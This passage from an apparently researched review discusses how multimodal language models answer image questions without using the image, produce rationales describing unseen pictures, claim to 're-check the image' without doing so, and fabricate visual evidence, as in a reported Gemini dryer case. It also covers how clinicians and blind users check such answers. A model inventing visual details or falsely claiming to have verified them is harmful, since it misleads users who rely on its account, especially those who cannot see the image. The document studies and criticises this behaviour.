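Without the images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average, and between 60% and 99% depending on the test. These figures overstate how much the models can work out without the images, because the formula does not subtract lucky guesses. One of the tests, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions about medical scans. A model that scored 70% with the scans would score about 50% by guessing at random without them, which gives a mirage score of 71%.

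The paper also claims that in every pairing of model and test, accuracy without images was higher than the accuracy the images added. Its own results for Gemini-3-Pro on MicroVQA, a set of microscopy questions, don't fit this claim. The model got 32.1% right without images and 68.8% with them, so the images added 36.7 points, more than the model scored without them. The settings may have differed between the two parts of the paper.

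A detailed rationale is very weak evidence that a model used the image. Asadi and colleagues trained a small, three-billion-parameter text-only language model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On new questions from the same collection, it outscored the large MLLMs and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%, probably because it had learned patterns in how the questions were written. It also produced rationales that described the X-rays, and some of these were indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

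Asadi and colleagues say explicitly that this doesn't mean models ignore the images they receive. They removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, then tested the models on the rest with the images restored. On MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level problems, GPT-5.1 still got 67.1% right, so it clearly used the images. On MicroVQA it got 15.4%, less than the 20% expected from picking at random among five options. The low score partly reflects the filtering, which left mostly questions whose wording suggests a wrong answer, but having the image rarely led the model to the right answer on those questions.

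It is harder to establish whether a model has ignored an image that is present. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) had two open models answer each question with and without its image. They labelled an answer mirage-like if the two answers agreed and used similar words, and not mirage-like if the model had said it couldn't answer without the image. They then used simple classifiers to predict the label from the model's internal states while it was answering with the image, and tested them on matched pairs, where guessing would be right half the time. The simplest classifier, using the states that each layer passes to the next, was right 57% to 75% of the time, depending on the model and the questions. A classifier that used the difference between the two members of a pair was right 71% to 97% of the time.

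Ben-Levi and colleagues hypothesize that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from language habits alone. In the other, it builds a false internal representation of a picture and answers from that, so removing textual clues from the training data would not be enough to fix it. Their labels are only a proxy, because a model that expects a yellow banana and receives a picture of one will give the same answer whether or not it uses the picture.

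### Why training allows it

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the problem to the training objective. Training lowers a loss, which measures how improbable the model considered the correct answers. They compare the best possible model that ignores images with the best possible model that uses them, and show that

loss when ignoring images − loss when using them = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

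H(A | Q) is the average uncertainty about the answer A when only the question Q is known, and H(A | Q, V) is the uncertainty that remains once the image V is known too. The difference is the information the image adds. If 95% of the bananas in the training pictures are yellow and the rest are green, a model that doesn't use the pictures loses only 0.29 bits per question about the bananas' colour. If the two colours were equally common, it would lose one bit. The more predictable the answers are, the less training pushes the model to use the image.

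Ordinary training data also contain no blank or mismatched pictures, so they don't teach the model to decline when it gets one. Ahmed and colleagues paired each training question with its proper image, a blank image, a wrong image of the same kind and an unrelated image, and trained the model to decline in the last three cases. An earlier stage of training had taught it to match questions with their images. Across 15 training runs on ten base models, the share of bad inputs that produced a mirage fell from 45.0–88.2% to 2.9–18.1%.

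Developers can train away much of this fault, but in four runs with one model, the trained versions also declined between 3.5% and 25.0% of the questions that came with a suitable image. Most of the remaining mirages involved the wrong image of the right kind, such as another patient's chest X-ray. Declining to describe a blank picture is also much easier than explaining a real one truthfully.

### "Let me check the image again"

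Many recent MLLMs write out long reasoning before they answer, often with remarks such as "Wait, let me check the figure again". Such a remark suggests to users that the model has verified its claim. Shi, Yang and colleagues tested whether it actually does so in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026).

The researchers first had a model reason about an image and a question. They then added a remark about checking the image to the end of its reasoning, and at the same moment replaced the image with a near-copy that had a different correct answer. In a geometry problem, for instance, one label might change. The model should reach the new answer if it used the image again as it continued, and keep the old one if it only continued its earlier text. They prepared 800 pairs of images, mostly mathematical diagrams, charts and exam figures.

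In a second version of the test, a user's message asked the model to check the image again, replacing the remark in the model's own text. The table gives the results for two sizes of Qwen3-VL. "Thinking" versions are trained to reason at length, and "Instruct" versions answer more directly.

| Model | New image, no earlier reasoning | After the model's own remark | After a user's request |
|---|---|---|---|
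| Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct | 69.1% | 46.6% | 58.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking | 76.0% | 36.6% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct | 81.1% | 61.3% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking | 88.8% | 34.1% | 85.4% |

All 15 models in the study did worse after their own remark, and larger models did no better. The Thinking versions generally did worst, although people value them for their careful reasoning. The models did about equally well on both images in a pair when they saw each one alone, so differences between the images don't explain the drop. Inserting the remark doesn't explain it either, because the largest Thinking model was only 35.3% accurate when the researchers waited for it to write a remark of its own and swapped the image at that point.

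The earlier reasoning seems to make the model stick to its first interpretation. The largest Thinking model scored 88.8% with none of that reasoning kept, and its accuracy fell steadily as the researchers kept more. But the length of the text can't fully explain the drop, because the user's request restored accuracy to 85.4% with the same reasoning still present.

Shi and colleagues found that part of the explanation is the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier word or image patch affects the next word. In the layers they examined most closely, attention to the image rose about twice as much after a user's request as after the model's own remark. Doubling the attention weights on the image raised the smaller Thinking model's accuracy from 36.6% to 54.8%. This is good evidence that low attention causes some of the failure, though more than half of the loss remained.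 The difference between the user's request and the model's remark probably comes from training. The remark continues a text that already favours an answer, whereas a new user message normally calls for a new response.

The percentages don't measure how often reasoning is wrong in ordinary use, because a user's image doesn't change halfway through an answer. The researchers could only test open models, since outsiders can't edit a closed model's half-finished answer. The right answer had changed in every trial, so we also don't know how often "check again" would make a model abandon a correct answer. Still, a user who doubts a claim is better off asking about it in a separate message than trusting a remark in the rationale.

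### Right answers and wrong regions

A box or heatmap might seem safer than a rationale because it refers to actual pixels. It can still be the wrong part of the picture. Azim, Borg and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Visual Language Models on Visual Grounding for Visually Impaired People*, studied this with VizWiz photographs. Their method resembles EAGLE. A separate program cuts the photograph into segments, and the method hides different combinations of them and measures how far the model's answer changes. The segments that do most to preserve the answer become the model's region. The researchers compared this with the region that people had marked as containing the answer:

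overlap = area in both regions ÷ area in either region

The best average overlap was 0.45 for Gemma3-4B and 0.43 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. When the researchers simply asked the Qwen model to give a box, the overlap was 0.33. Azim and colleagues conclude that the models tend to answer correctly without relying on the right region.

Their data support this only weakly. Gemma answered correctly just 38% of the time and Qwen 60%. The averages for answers and regions are separate, so they don't show how many right answers came with a wrong region. Overlap is also a harsh measure, because it can be low even when the model's region includes everything the model needs. If the model's region is a whole medicine bottle and the marked region is a label covering a third of it, the overlap is 0.33.

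The overlap score also depends on the program that cuts up the photograph. On 50 photographs, a better program raised Gemma's overlap from 0.35 to 0.45 with no change to the model. The researchers acknowledge that they can't yet attribute the low scores to the models. Both models are also very small by current standards.

Other papers support the general point more convincingly. *Journey Before Destination* (2025) reports that models often reach correct final answers through reasoning steps that don't match the image. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) describes the reverse, where a model's deeper layers focus on the right region but its answer is still wrong.

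Grounding training requires a model to point at the things it mentions. *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Vision-Language Models*, a survey by Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit (2025), notes that later research did not find that this training reduces invented objects. The survey explains that one might expect a reduction because a model that has to commit to a place in the picture should rely less on its language prior.

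Geigle, Timofte and Glavaš (2024) ran a controlled experiment on whether grounding tasks, which train a model to link objects to their locations in an image, reduce hallucination (*Does Object Grounding Really Reduce Hallucination of Large Vision-Language Models?*). They built MLLMs on three small language models and varied only whether the training data included these tasks. In one task, the model gave the bounding box for a described object or described the contents of a given box. In the other, it wrote captions with coordinates for each object it mentioned. Neither task had more than a slight effect on how often the models invented objects, in free captions or in answers to yes-or-no questions.

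Requiring coordinates in every caption slightly reduced invented objects, but the captions became less detailed. In most cases, having to draw a box did not stop a model from describing something that wasn't there, and the model drew a box for it anyway.

These models date from 2024, and newer training methods may do better. In *Saliency-R1*, Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026) reward a model when the image regions that influence its reasoning overlap with boxes drawn by people. This targets what the model relies on, whereas the earlier tasks only taught models to write coordinates. They report more faithful reasoning and better task performance.

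TechRadar's *‘I don't understand how this happens’* describes a cruder failure of visual evidence. A Reddit user sent Gemini a photograph of the inside of a broken dryer, and Gemini claimed that the heating element had a break in it. The user couldn't find the break and asked for an arrow. Gemini returned a picture with an arrow and a broken coil that was not in the original. Image-editing models usually generate a whole new picture instead of drawing on the old one, so the "evidence" came from the same source as the claim. An app can avoid this problem if the model outputs only coordinates and the app draws the arrow on the original photograph. This is one person's account, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

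### What each position can reply

These results support the view that explanations persuade more than they inform. A model can easily produce a convincing false rationale, giving specific visual details without an image or claiming to have checked when it has not. However, none of these experiments measured what users believed, so they do not show how many people would accept such a rationale.

Researchers who think explanations expose errors can answer that the model doesn't have to be faithful, as long as the user can compare the explanation with the picture. A user who has the photograph can easily refute an invented licence plate number. Even the unwanted boxes in the experiment by Geigle and colleagues could be useful, since a box labelled "fence" around an empty lawn makes the mistake obvious. This argument works better for boxes on the original photograph than for rationales, and it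 doesn't apply when a plate is too blurred to read.

Checking explanations before showing them is difficult because the verifier behind Visual Fidelity could confirm a detail based on how likely it is, without using the image. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* that plausible explanations make MLLM judges more willing to accept answers, including wrong ones.

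A developer can test for this by giving the verifier the same question with the image removed. If it still confirms the detail, its confirmation is weak evidence that the detail is in the image. Asadi and colleagues recommend such comparisons, and report that they eliminated mirages in a companion study on heart images without reducing diagnostic accuracy. The question should not mention that the image is missing. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that it was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell, so a developer who relied on that version would underestimate how much the model can answer without the image.

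The checker can also be a different kind of program. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) used a separate image–text encoder to measure how well a picture fits the question. Across 14 MLLMs, mirage rates were between 57.3% and 75.0% without this check and 7.5% with it. But the encoder correctly classified only 83.5% of the pictures as related, unrelated, or blank or noisy. A picture can also fit the question when the answer is wrong, as when a model is asked the colour of a chair in a photograph and says a brown chair is blue.

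To check the claim itself, an app needs a program that searches the picture for the thing described. VBackChecker's outlines are not a fully independent check, because the system draws them only after its own MLLM has accepted the description. An object detector given only the photograph and the word "fence" cannot be influenced by earlier reasoning, although it may still miss a fence in the shadows.

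Showing users where models disagree can expose invented details, because models tend to invent different ones. When asked to identify an object in the sky from a picture that didn't exist, Gemini-3-Pro answered Mars, GPT-4.1 answered Saturn and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the Moon. A user who saw all three answers would have known that something was wrong without needing a faithful explanation from any of the models. The comparison fails when the models rely on the same expectation instead of the picture. For example, all three may call a green banana yellow because bananas are usually yellow.

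Evidence from a second model or a separate locator avoids only part of the problem, because any evidence other than the unaltered photograph can also contain model errors.

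## Whether the user can check the image

The second question dividing the four positions is whether the user can check the image. The unaltered photograph contains no model errors, but it helps only someone who can see it and knows what to look for. Suppose an MLLM identifies a wild mushroom as an edible chanterelle "because it has blunt ridges under the cap instead of gills". An experienced forager knows that a poisonous lookalike has gills and can check the photograph for ridges. A novice can see lines under the cap but may not know whether they are ridges or gills. A blind person has to rely on the model's explanation unless they can check some other way.

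People who think explanations expose errors are mostly thinking of users like the forager. Much of the evidence that explanations persuade comes from experiments on people who had no picture and knew little about the subject. Their position is closer to the blind person's, so both sides could be right about different users.

### Doctors reading chest X-rays

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) tested explanations on 85 doctors and medical students. They mainly wanted people who had learned to read chest X-rays but had not specialised in radiology, because such people know enough to question an AI system but might still want its help.

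Each participant judged 80 X-rays. Each X-ray came with some background on the patient and a single finding suggested by the AI, such as pneumonia. Participants rated the finding "not present", "maybe present" or "definitely present". They saw only the suggestion for 20 of the X-rays, and also saw a heatmap for 20, a written explanation for 20, and both for 20. The suggestions were right 70% of the time. To keep participants trying, the researchers doubled the pay of the fifth who performed best.

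The AI was a small system built for chest X-rays, not a current MLLM. An image classifier made the suggestion, and a text generator trained on sentences from real radiology reports explained it. The heatmaps came from Grad-CAM, a common method that highlights the areas of an image that most influenced a classifier's output. Participants believed they were using four different AI models, but the same classifier made all the suggestions.

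This study stands out because three experienced radiologists judged the explanations separately from the suggestions. They rated how much of each explanation was correct, from 1 to 7. A wrong diagnosis can come with a largely correct explanation, for example if the text correctly locates a shadow in the lower lung but the shadow isn't pneumonia. Kayser and colleagues split the explanations into a more correct and a less correct half, then named the four combinations of right or wrong suggestion and more or less correct explanation.

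| | Less correct explanation | More correct explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong suggestion** | Revealing: bad reasons can expose the error | Misleading: true details support a wrong diagnosis |
| **Right suggestion** | Confusing: bad reasons cast doubt on a right diagnosis | Convincing: good reasons support a right diagnosis |

Across all cases, participants' accuracy did not differ significantly between conditions. Differences appeared when the researchers separated the AI's right suggestions from its wrong ones. When the AI was wrong, participants who saw only a written explanation were 7.3 percentage points less accurate than those who saw both a written explanation and a heatmap, and 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw only a heatmap. In the misleading cases, the written explanation made people 10.1 points more likely to agree with the wrong suggestion than seeing no explanation.

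The same readiness to agree with the AI helped participants when the AI was right but its explanation was poor. In those cases, people with written explanations were 6.6 points more accurate than people with heatmaps and 5.7 points more accurate than people with both. Participants agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time when it gave written explanations and an average of 63.8% of the time otherwise. This looks mostly like a shift in response bias, much as in the text-only experiments, even though these participants could see the image and had some training in reading it.

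Combining a heatmap with text improved accuracy only when the quality of the explanation matched that of the suggestion, as in the revealing and convincing cases. In those cases, accuracy with both was 6.3 points higher than with no explanation, 7.1 points higher than with text alone and 4.5 points higher than with a heatmap alone. In the researchers' statistical model, accuracy in these cases was 76.5% with text alone and therefore about 84% with the combination. When the quality did not match, heatmaps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points and the combination lowered it by 3.9, although the second figure falls just short of statistical significance.

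Kayser and colleagues think people combine the visual and written clues. This plausibly works because the two can conflict. If the text describes a shadow at the base of the left lung and the heatmap highlights the right shoulder, a doctor has reason for doubt before making a diagnosis. Wrong suggestions usually came with less correct explanations, so the correctness of the explanation probably matches that of the suggestion in most real cases, but a doctor can't tell whether it does in the case on the screen. The evidence is also somewhat fragile, because several of the differences are significant only at the 5% level, before any correction for the number of comparisons.

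These results complicate checking explanations against the image before showing them. A filter that passes only true explanations would let through the misleading ones, which did the most damage when explanations were written. It would also block the revealing ones, which help people notice that the AI is wrong. He and colleagues designed Contrastiveness for the first problem, and its score is low when a rationale fits other answers equally well. Their method does not address the second problem, although showing a low score beside a bad explanation, rather than replacing the explanation with the score, would at least give the user both clues.

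Judging the explanations by participants' preferences would have led to a different conclusion. About 78% ranked the system with written explanations first or second of the four, while only 23% ranked the one with heatmaps that high. They also thought the heatmap system was 17% less accurate than the one with written explanations. Explanations slowed decisions slightly, from an average of 36 seconds without any to 43 seconds with both types.

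### Seeing without knowing

In *Do Language Models Help or Harm?*, Naiseh, Zieni and colleagues (2026) had people identify dog breeds with help from an AI system. Anyone can see a dog's ears and coat, but fewer people know which features distinguish two similar terriers. All participants saw Grad-CAM heatmaps alone for some predictions and heatmaps with a GPT-4o narrative for others. Some predictions in each condition were wrong.

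The narratives made people more confident, especially when the prediction was right, but did not improve their overall accuracy. Adding narratives to heatmaps also made people more likely to accept a wrong prediction. In the X-ray study, by contrast, people given both text and heatmaps resisted wrong suggestions about as well as people given heatmaps alone.

Expertise could explain the difference. A doctor who reads "shadow at the left base" can look there and judge whether the shadow suggests pneumonia. Someone who reads that a dog's wiry coat and folded ears are typical of a breed can confirm both features, and may then feel that they have confirmed the breed, even though another breed has the same features. However, the two studies also differ in the source of the text. The X-ray explanations came from a system that shared its image encoder with the classifier, while the dog explanations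 came from GPT-4o, a general model that can write a good case for almost any breed. To separate these possible causes, a study would need to compare experts and novices who see the same explanations.

A novice might find an alternative more useful than a reason. The novice could compare the dog in question with photographs of the two most likely breeds and judge which looks more similar, without knowing the breed standards. This test would still not be reliable.

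### When anyone could check

People need no expertise to check most claims about an everyday photograph, so the remaining obstacle is effort. Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues measured this effort with short video clips in *Comparison of Text-Based Inputs for Human-in-the-Loop Feedback in Vision–Language Models*. They analyzed data from 136 people (median age 20) who compared each clip with a one-sentence description, working through up to 100 clips in 30 minutes. Half of the descriptions were correct, a quarter had one error, 15% had two and 10% were entirely wrong. A typical error was "Person carries bags of books up the stairs" for someone carrying paper towels.

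Each person used one of four ways to respond: answering yes or no, selecting the words that were wrong, replacing them, or writing freely. Answering yes or no was fastest, followed by selecting words, and the two methods that involved typing took much longer. Everyone sped up, mostly after the first 25 clips, probably because of practice. The quality of their answers fell only in the last 25 clips, most steeply for free writing, which had scored highest at first but ended below selecting and replacing words.

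The quality scores are not fully comparable across methods. For most methods, the score was the share of a description's parts that the person handled correctly. "A person puts a pile of clothes on the floor" has four parts, so someone who overlooked one wrong part would still score 0.75, but would score 0 if answering yes or no. People who wrote freely or replaced words could also score above 1 by adding correct details. Free writing's early lead over yes-or-no answers may therefore be largely due to the scoring, so the decline over time within each method is better evidence.

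The main analysis also excluded the correct descriptions, so it gives no false alarm rate and we can't calculate d′. It excluded 13 people whose average score was below 60%, so the results don't include the least careful participants.

Even so, the study gives reason to doubt that sighted users who can check an image will keep doing so carefully. The participants had only one task, knew they were looking for errors, and found one in every second description, yet their attention slipped within half an hour. Someone using an assistant with a low error rate has much less reason to keep looking. Selecting or replacing words gave steadier results than the other methods, and Shahriari and colleagues suggest that this was because people had to attend to each word. An explanation that draws attention to one part of the picture might do the same with less work, but the study did not test any explanations.

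In *The Illusion of Competence*, people could see the picture when they judged answers, but the mistakes were so obvious that people rarely accepted the wrong answers, with or without a rationale. Kayser et al. and Naiseh et al. also kept the image in view while varying the explanation, but their participants judged a single label each time, whereas a description by a current MLLM contains many claims, most of them true.

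### What blind users get wrong answers about

*How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports how often an MLLM misleads people who can't easily check what it says. Between October and December 2024, 20 blind and low-vision people each used an app built on GPT-4o in their daily lives for two weeks. They took a photograph, heard a one-sentence description and could then ask questions. The researchers compared the answers with the photographs.

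About 92% of the first descriptions contained no hallucination, but answers to follow-up questions were much worse. Of the 549 questions that could be answered from the photographs, GPT-4o answered 56.6% correctly, 6.4% incompletely but without saying anything false, and 22.2% with some false information. It refused to answer most of the rest. When it did give a real answer, that answer was at least partly false 26% of the time.

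A short description can stick to the most obvious things in a picture, while a question often concerns a detail that matters to the user. Questions about text were the most common and had the most errors. GPT-4o refused or failed to answer many of the 156 questions about text, and 54 of the answers it did give (46%) contained something false. The errors included wrong cooking times, addresses and medicine doses, such as 100 mg for 200 mg. It correctly answered 77.1% of questions about colours and other visual features. Newer models probably read labels better than GPT-4o, but these figures come from photographs that people took because they needed the answer.

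Participants rated their trust at 3.76 out of 5 on average, and gave one of the two lowest ratings to fewer than 6% of their entries. Each rating covered a whole entry, including the usually accurate description, so the ratings aren't directly comparable to the error rate for questions. Low ratings typically came after someone had discovered the error by acting on the answer or asking a sighted person. For example, one participant asked whether some cheese had blue mould. The app found none, but a friend nearby saw the mould.

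Users can come to trust unreliable answers if they miss most of the errors. If 26% of answers contain an error and the user discovers one error in five, the app will seem wrong only about 5% of the time. One participant gradually stopped comparing answers with other sources because the app had seemed accurate so often. Inexperience doesn't explain this trust, since all the participants already used such apps regularly and the researchers had told them not to base critical decisions on this one alone.

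In *Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026), 11 blind people used Be My AI, a commercial app that describes photographs, in a laboratory and then for ten days at home and elsewhere. The researchers analysed 418 conversations. Participants considered most of them successful, but they could only take into account the errors they noticed. When the app gave "February 2024" as the expiry date of a bag of salad, the user knew the salad couldn't be that old. A few people accepted wrong answers about microwave panels and washing machine dials, where they had no such knowledge to check the answer against.

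### How blind people check

For *Misfitting With AI* (2024), Alharbi, Lor and colleagues interviewed 26 people in September and October 2023, all but one of them totally blind, about how they deal with errors. Only seven used Be My AI, and the others relied on older programs that read text or recognise objects. The error rates of those programs are a poor guide to those of MLLMs, but most of the participants' ways of checking don't depend on the app.

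Many people start by testing an app on things they already know. One person took Be My AI to a familiar bar, where it listed brands that the bar didn't sell. Such tests show which kinds of questions the app handles badly, but they don't verify its later answers.

Users can settle some claims immediately by touch or hearing. One participant shakes tins to tell beans from tomatoes. When an app identified a packet as a possible ice pop, another participant could feel that it was corn on the cob. A third rejected "light blue" as the colour of a shirt because the fabric felt like that of his lavender one. These checks work for shape, weight, texture and sound, but they can't verify a printed dose, and they can verify colour only if the person remembers how the garment feels.

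People can sometimes test an answer safely by acting on it. One participant had Be My AI read out the extension number of his work phone so that he could give it to his family. He rang the number first and reached the school counsellor instead.

When a photograph misses the label, the user can take another. In the study by Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues, more photographs resolved 66% of the cases where the information was missing or unreadable. But the user has to know that something is missing, and GPT-4o in the diary study often gave confident answers about unreadable text. Participants in both studies wanted better guidance on aiming the camera. Those interviewed by Alharbi and colleagues also couldn't tell whether an error came from the app or from their own photograph.

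A second app can reveal a conflict without resolving it. When one program described an object as a clock and another described it as a hat, the participant didn't know whether it was either. Chen, Iyer and Pavel's comparison of nine descriptions makes this check quicker, but when the descriptions disagree, the user still doesn't know which, if any, is right. Many people then ask someone who can see. They might ask a driver about the colour of a shirt in passing, but plan ahead to ask a trusted relative about something important. Asking also has drawbacks, including the loss of privacy when the photograph shows a bank letter or a medical result.

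People also question the app itself. When Be My AI gave the price of a dog bed as $699.90, the user asked whether the label said $69.99, and the app corrected itself. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had read the label again or merely agreed. The experiments by Shi and colleagues suggest that a new message from the user makes a model use the image more, but this question also contained the answer the user expected. Asking the app to read the digits on the price tag one by one would have been a better test. The app doesn't always correct itself when the user is right. It still called one participant's white cane a "hiking pole" after the participant asked whether it was a cane.

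Interview participants disagreed about whether apps should state their confidence. Some thought a figure such as 80% would save time, because they would know when to find a human reader. One wanted to hear which part of a document was uncertain. Another pointed out that the app has nothing to compare its reading with, so it can't measure its own accuracy. Some didn't want more to listen to.

### The cost of listening

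A sighted reader can skip a rationale, but a screen reader user has to listen to it or risk missing the useful part. In everyday use, participants in the Be My AI study typed or dictated a median of 10 words per conversation and received 160. Listening to 160 words takes 48 seconds at 200 words a minute. Many screen reader users listen faster, but a 60-word rationale would still lengthen the response by more than a third.

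The app made this worse by describing the whole photograph before the user could ask anything. Six of the 11 participants considered that a critical limitation. One person looking for a TV remote would have preferred to hear just that it wasn't in the picture, so she could take the next photograph. A University of Maryland news article about the study (Robinson, 2026) describes a man who photographed his sausages about four times to find out whether they had browned. He would have preferred to hear that they needed about five more minutes.

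In the cost-benefit account by Vasconcelos and colleagues, an explanation is useful because it makes an answer easier to check. A typical rationale only adds work for a blind user, because it takes time to hear and gives them nothing they can check. If a wrong answer could do serious harm, as with a medicine, it is worth calling a sighted person whatever the rationale contains, and if a wrong answer would be harmless, the rationale isn't worth the time it takes to hear.

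An explanation that tells the user how to check the answer could work like the box around the chair. Participants in the Be My AI study disliked locations such as "top left of the image" and preferred directions from their own hand or from an object whose position they knew. "The bottle to the left of your hand has a ridged cap, and the shampoo's cap is smooth" lets the user check by touch. For printed text, the equivalent might be "Your thumb is covering the dose. Move your thumb and take another photo." Users wouldn't have to take such explanations on trust, and the explanations should be short enough to listen to. They would also need to be right about where things are, and questions about location were among those that GPT-4o most often got wrong in the diary study.

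None of the three studies with blind participants compared different explanations of the same answer. He and colleagues came closer by hiding the image from participants, but they did not specifically recruit blind people. Their participants also could not touch the object shown, take another photograph or ask a friend, so they may have depended more on the rationale than a blind person at home would. The table shows what each group can check and which explanations researchers have tested with them.

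| User group | What they can check | Explanations tested with them |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians looking at a scan | Whether the marked area fits the diagnosis, though often not with certainty | Heatmaps, written explanations and both together, by Kayser and colleagues |
| Sighted people looking at everyday things | Colours, small counts and positions, once they know where to look | Rationales from small, older systems, by Sieker and colleagues; circles on the picture, rated only for correctness and helpfulness, by Sarch and colleagues |
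| Sighted people without the necessary expertise | Whether the features mentioned are visible, but not what they imply | Heatmaps with and without narratives, by Naiseh and colleagues |
| People judging an answer without the image | Whether the text is plausible and consistent | Rationales with and without quality scores, by He and colleagues |
| BLV users | What they can feel, hear, remember, photograph again or ask someone about | Lists and summaries of where nine descriptions differ, by Chen, Iyer and Pavel |
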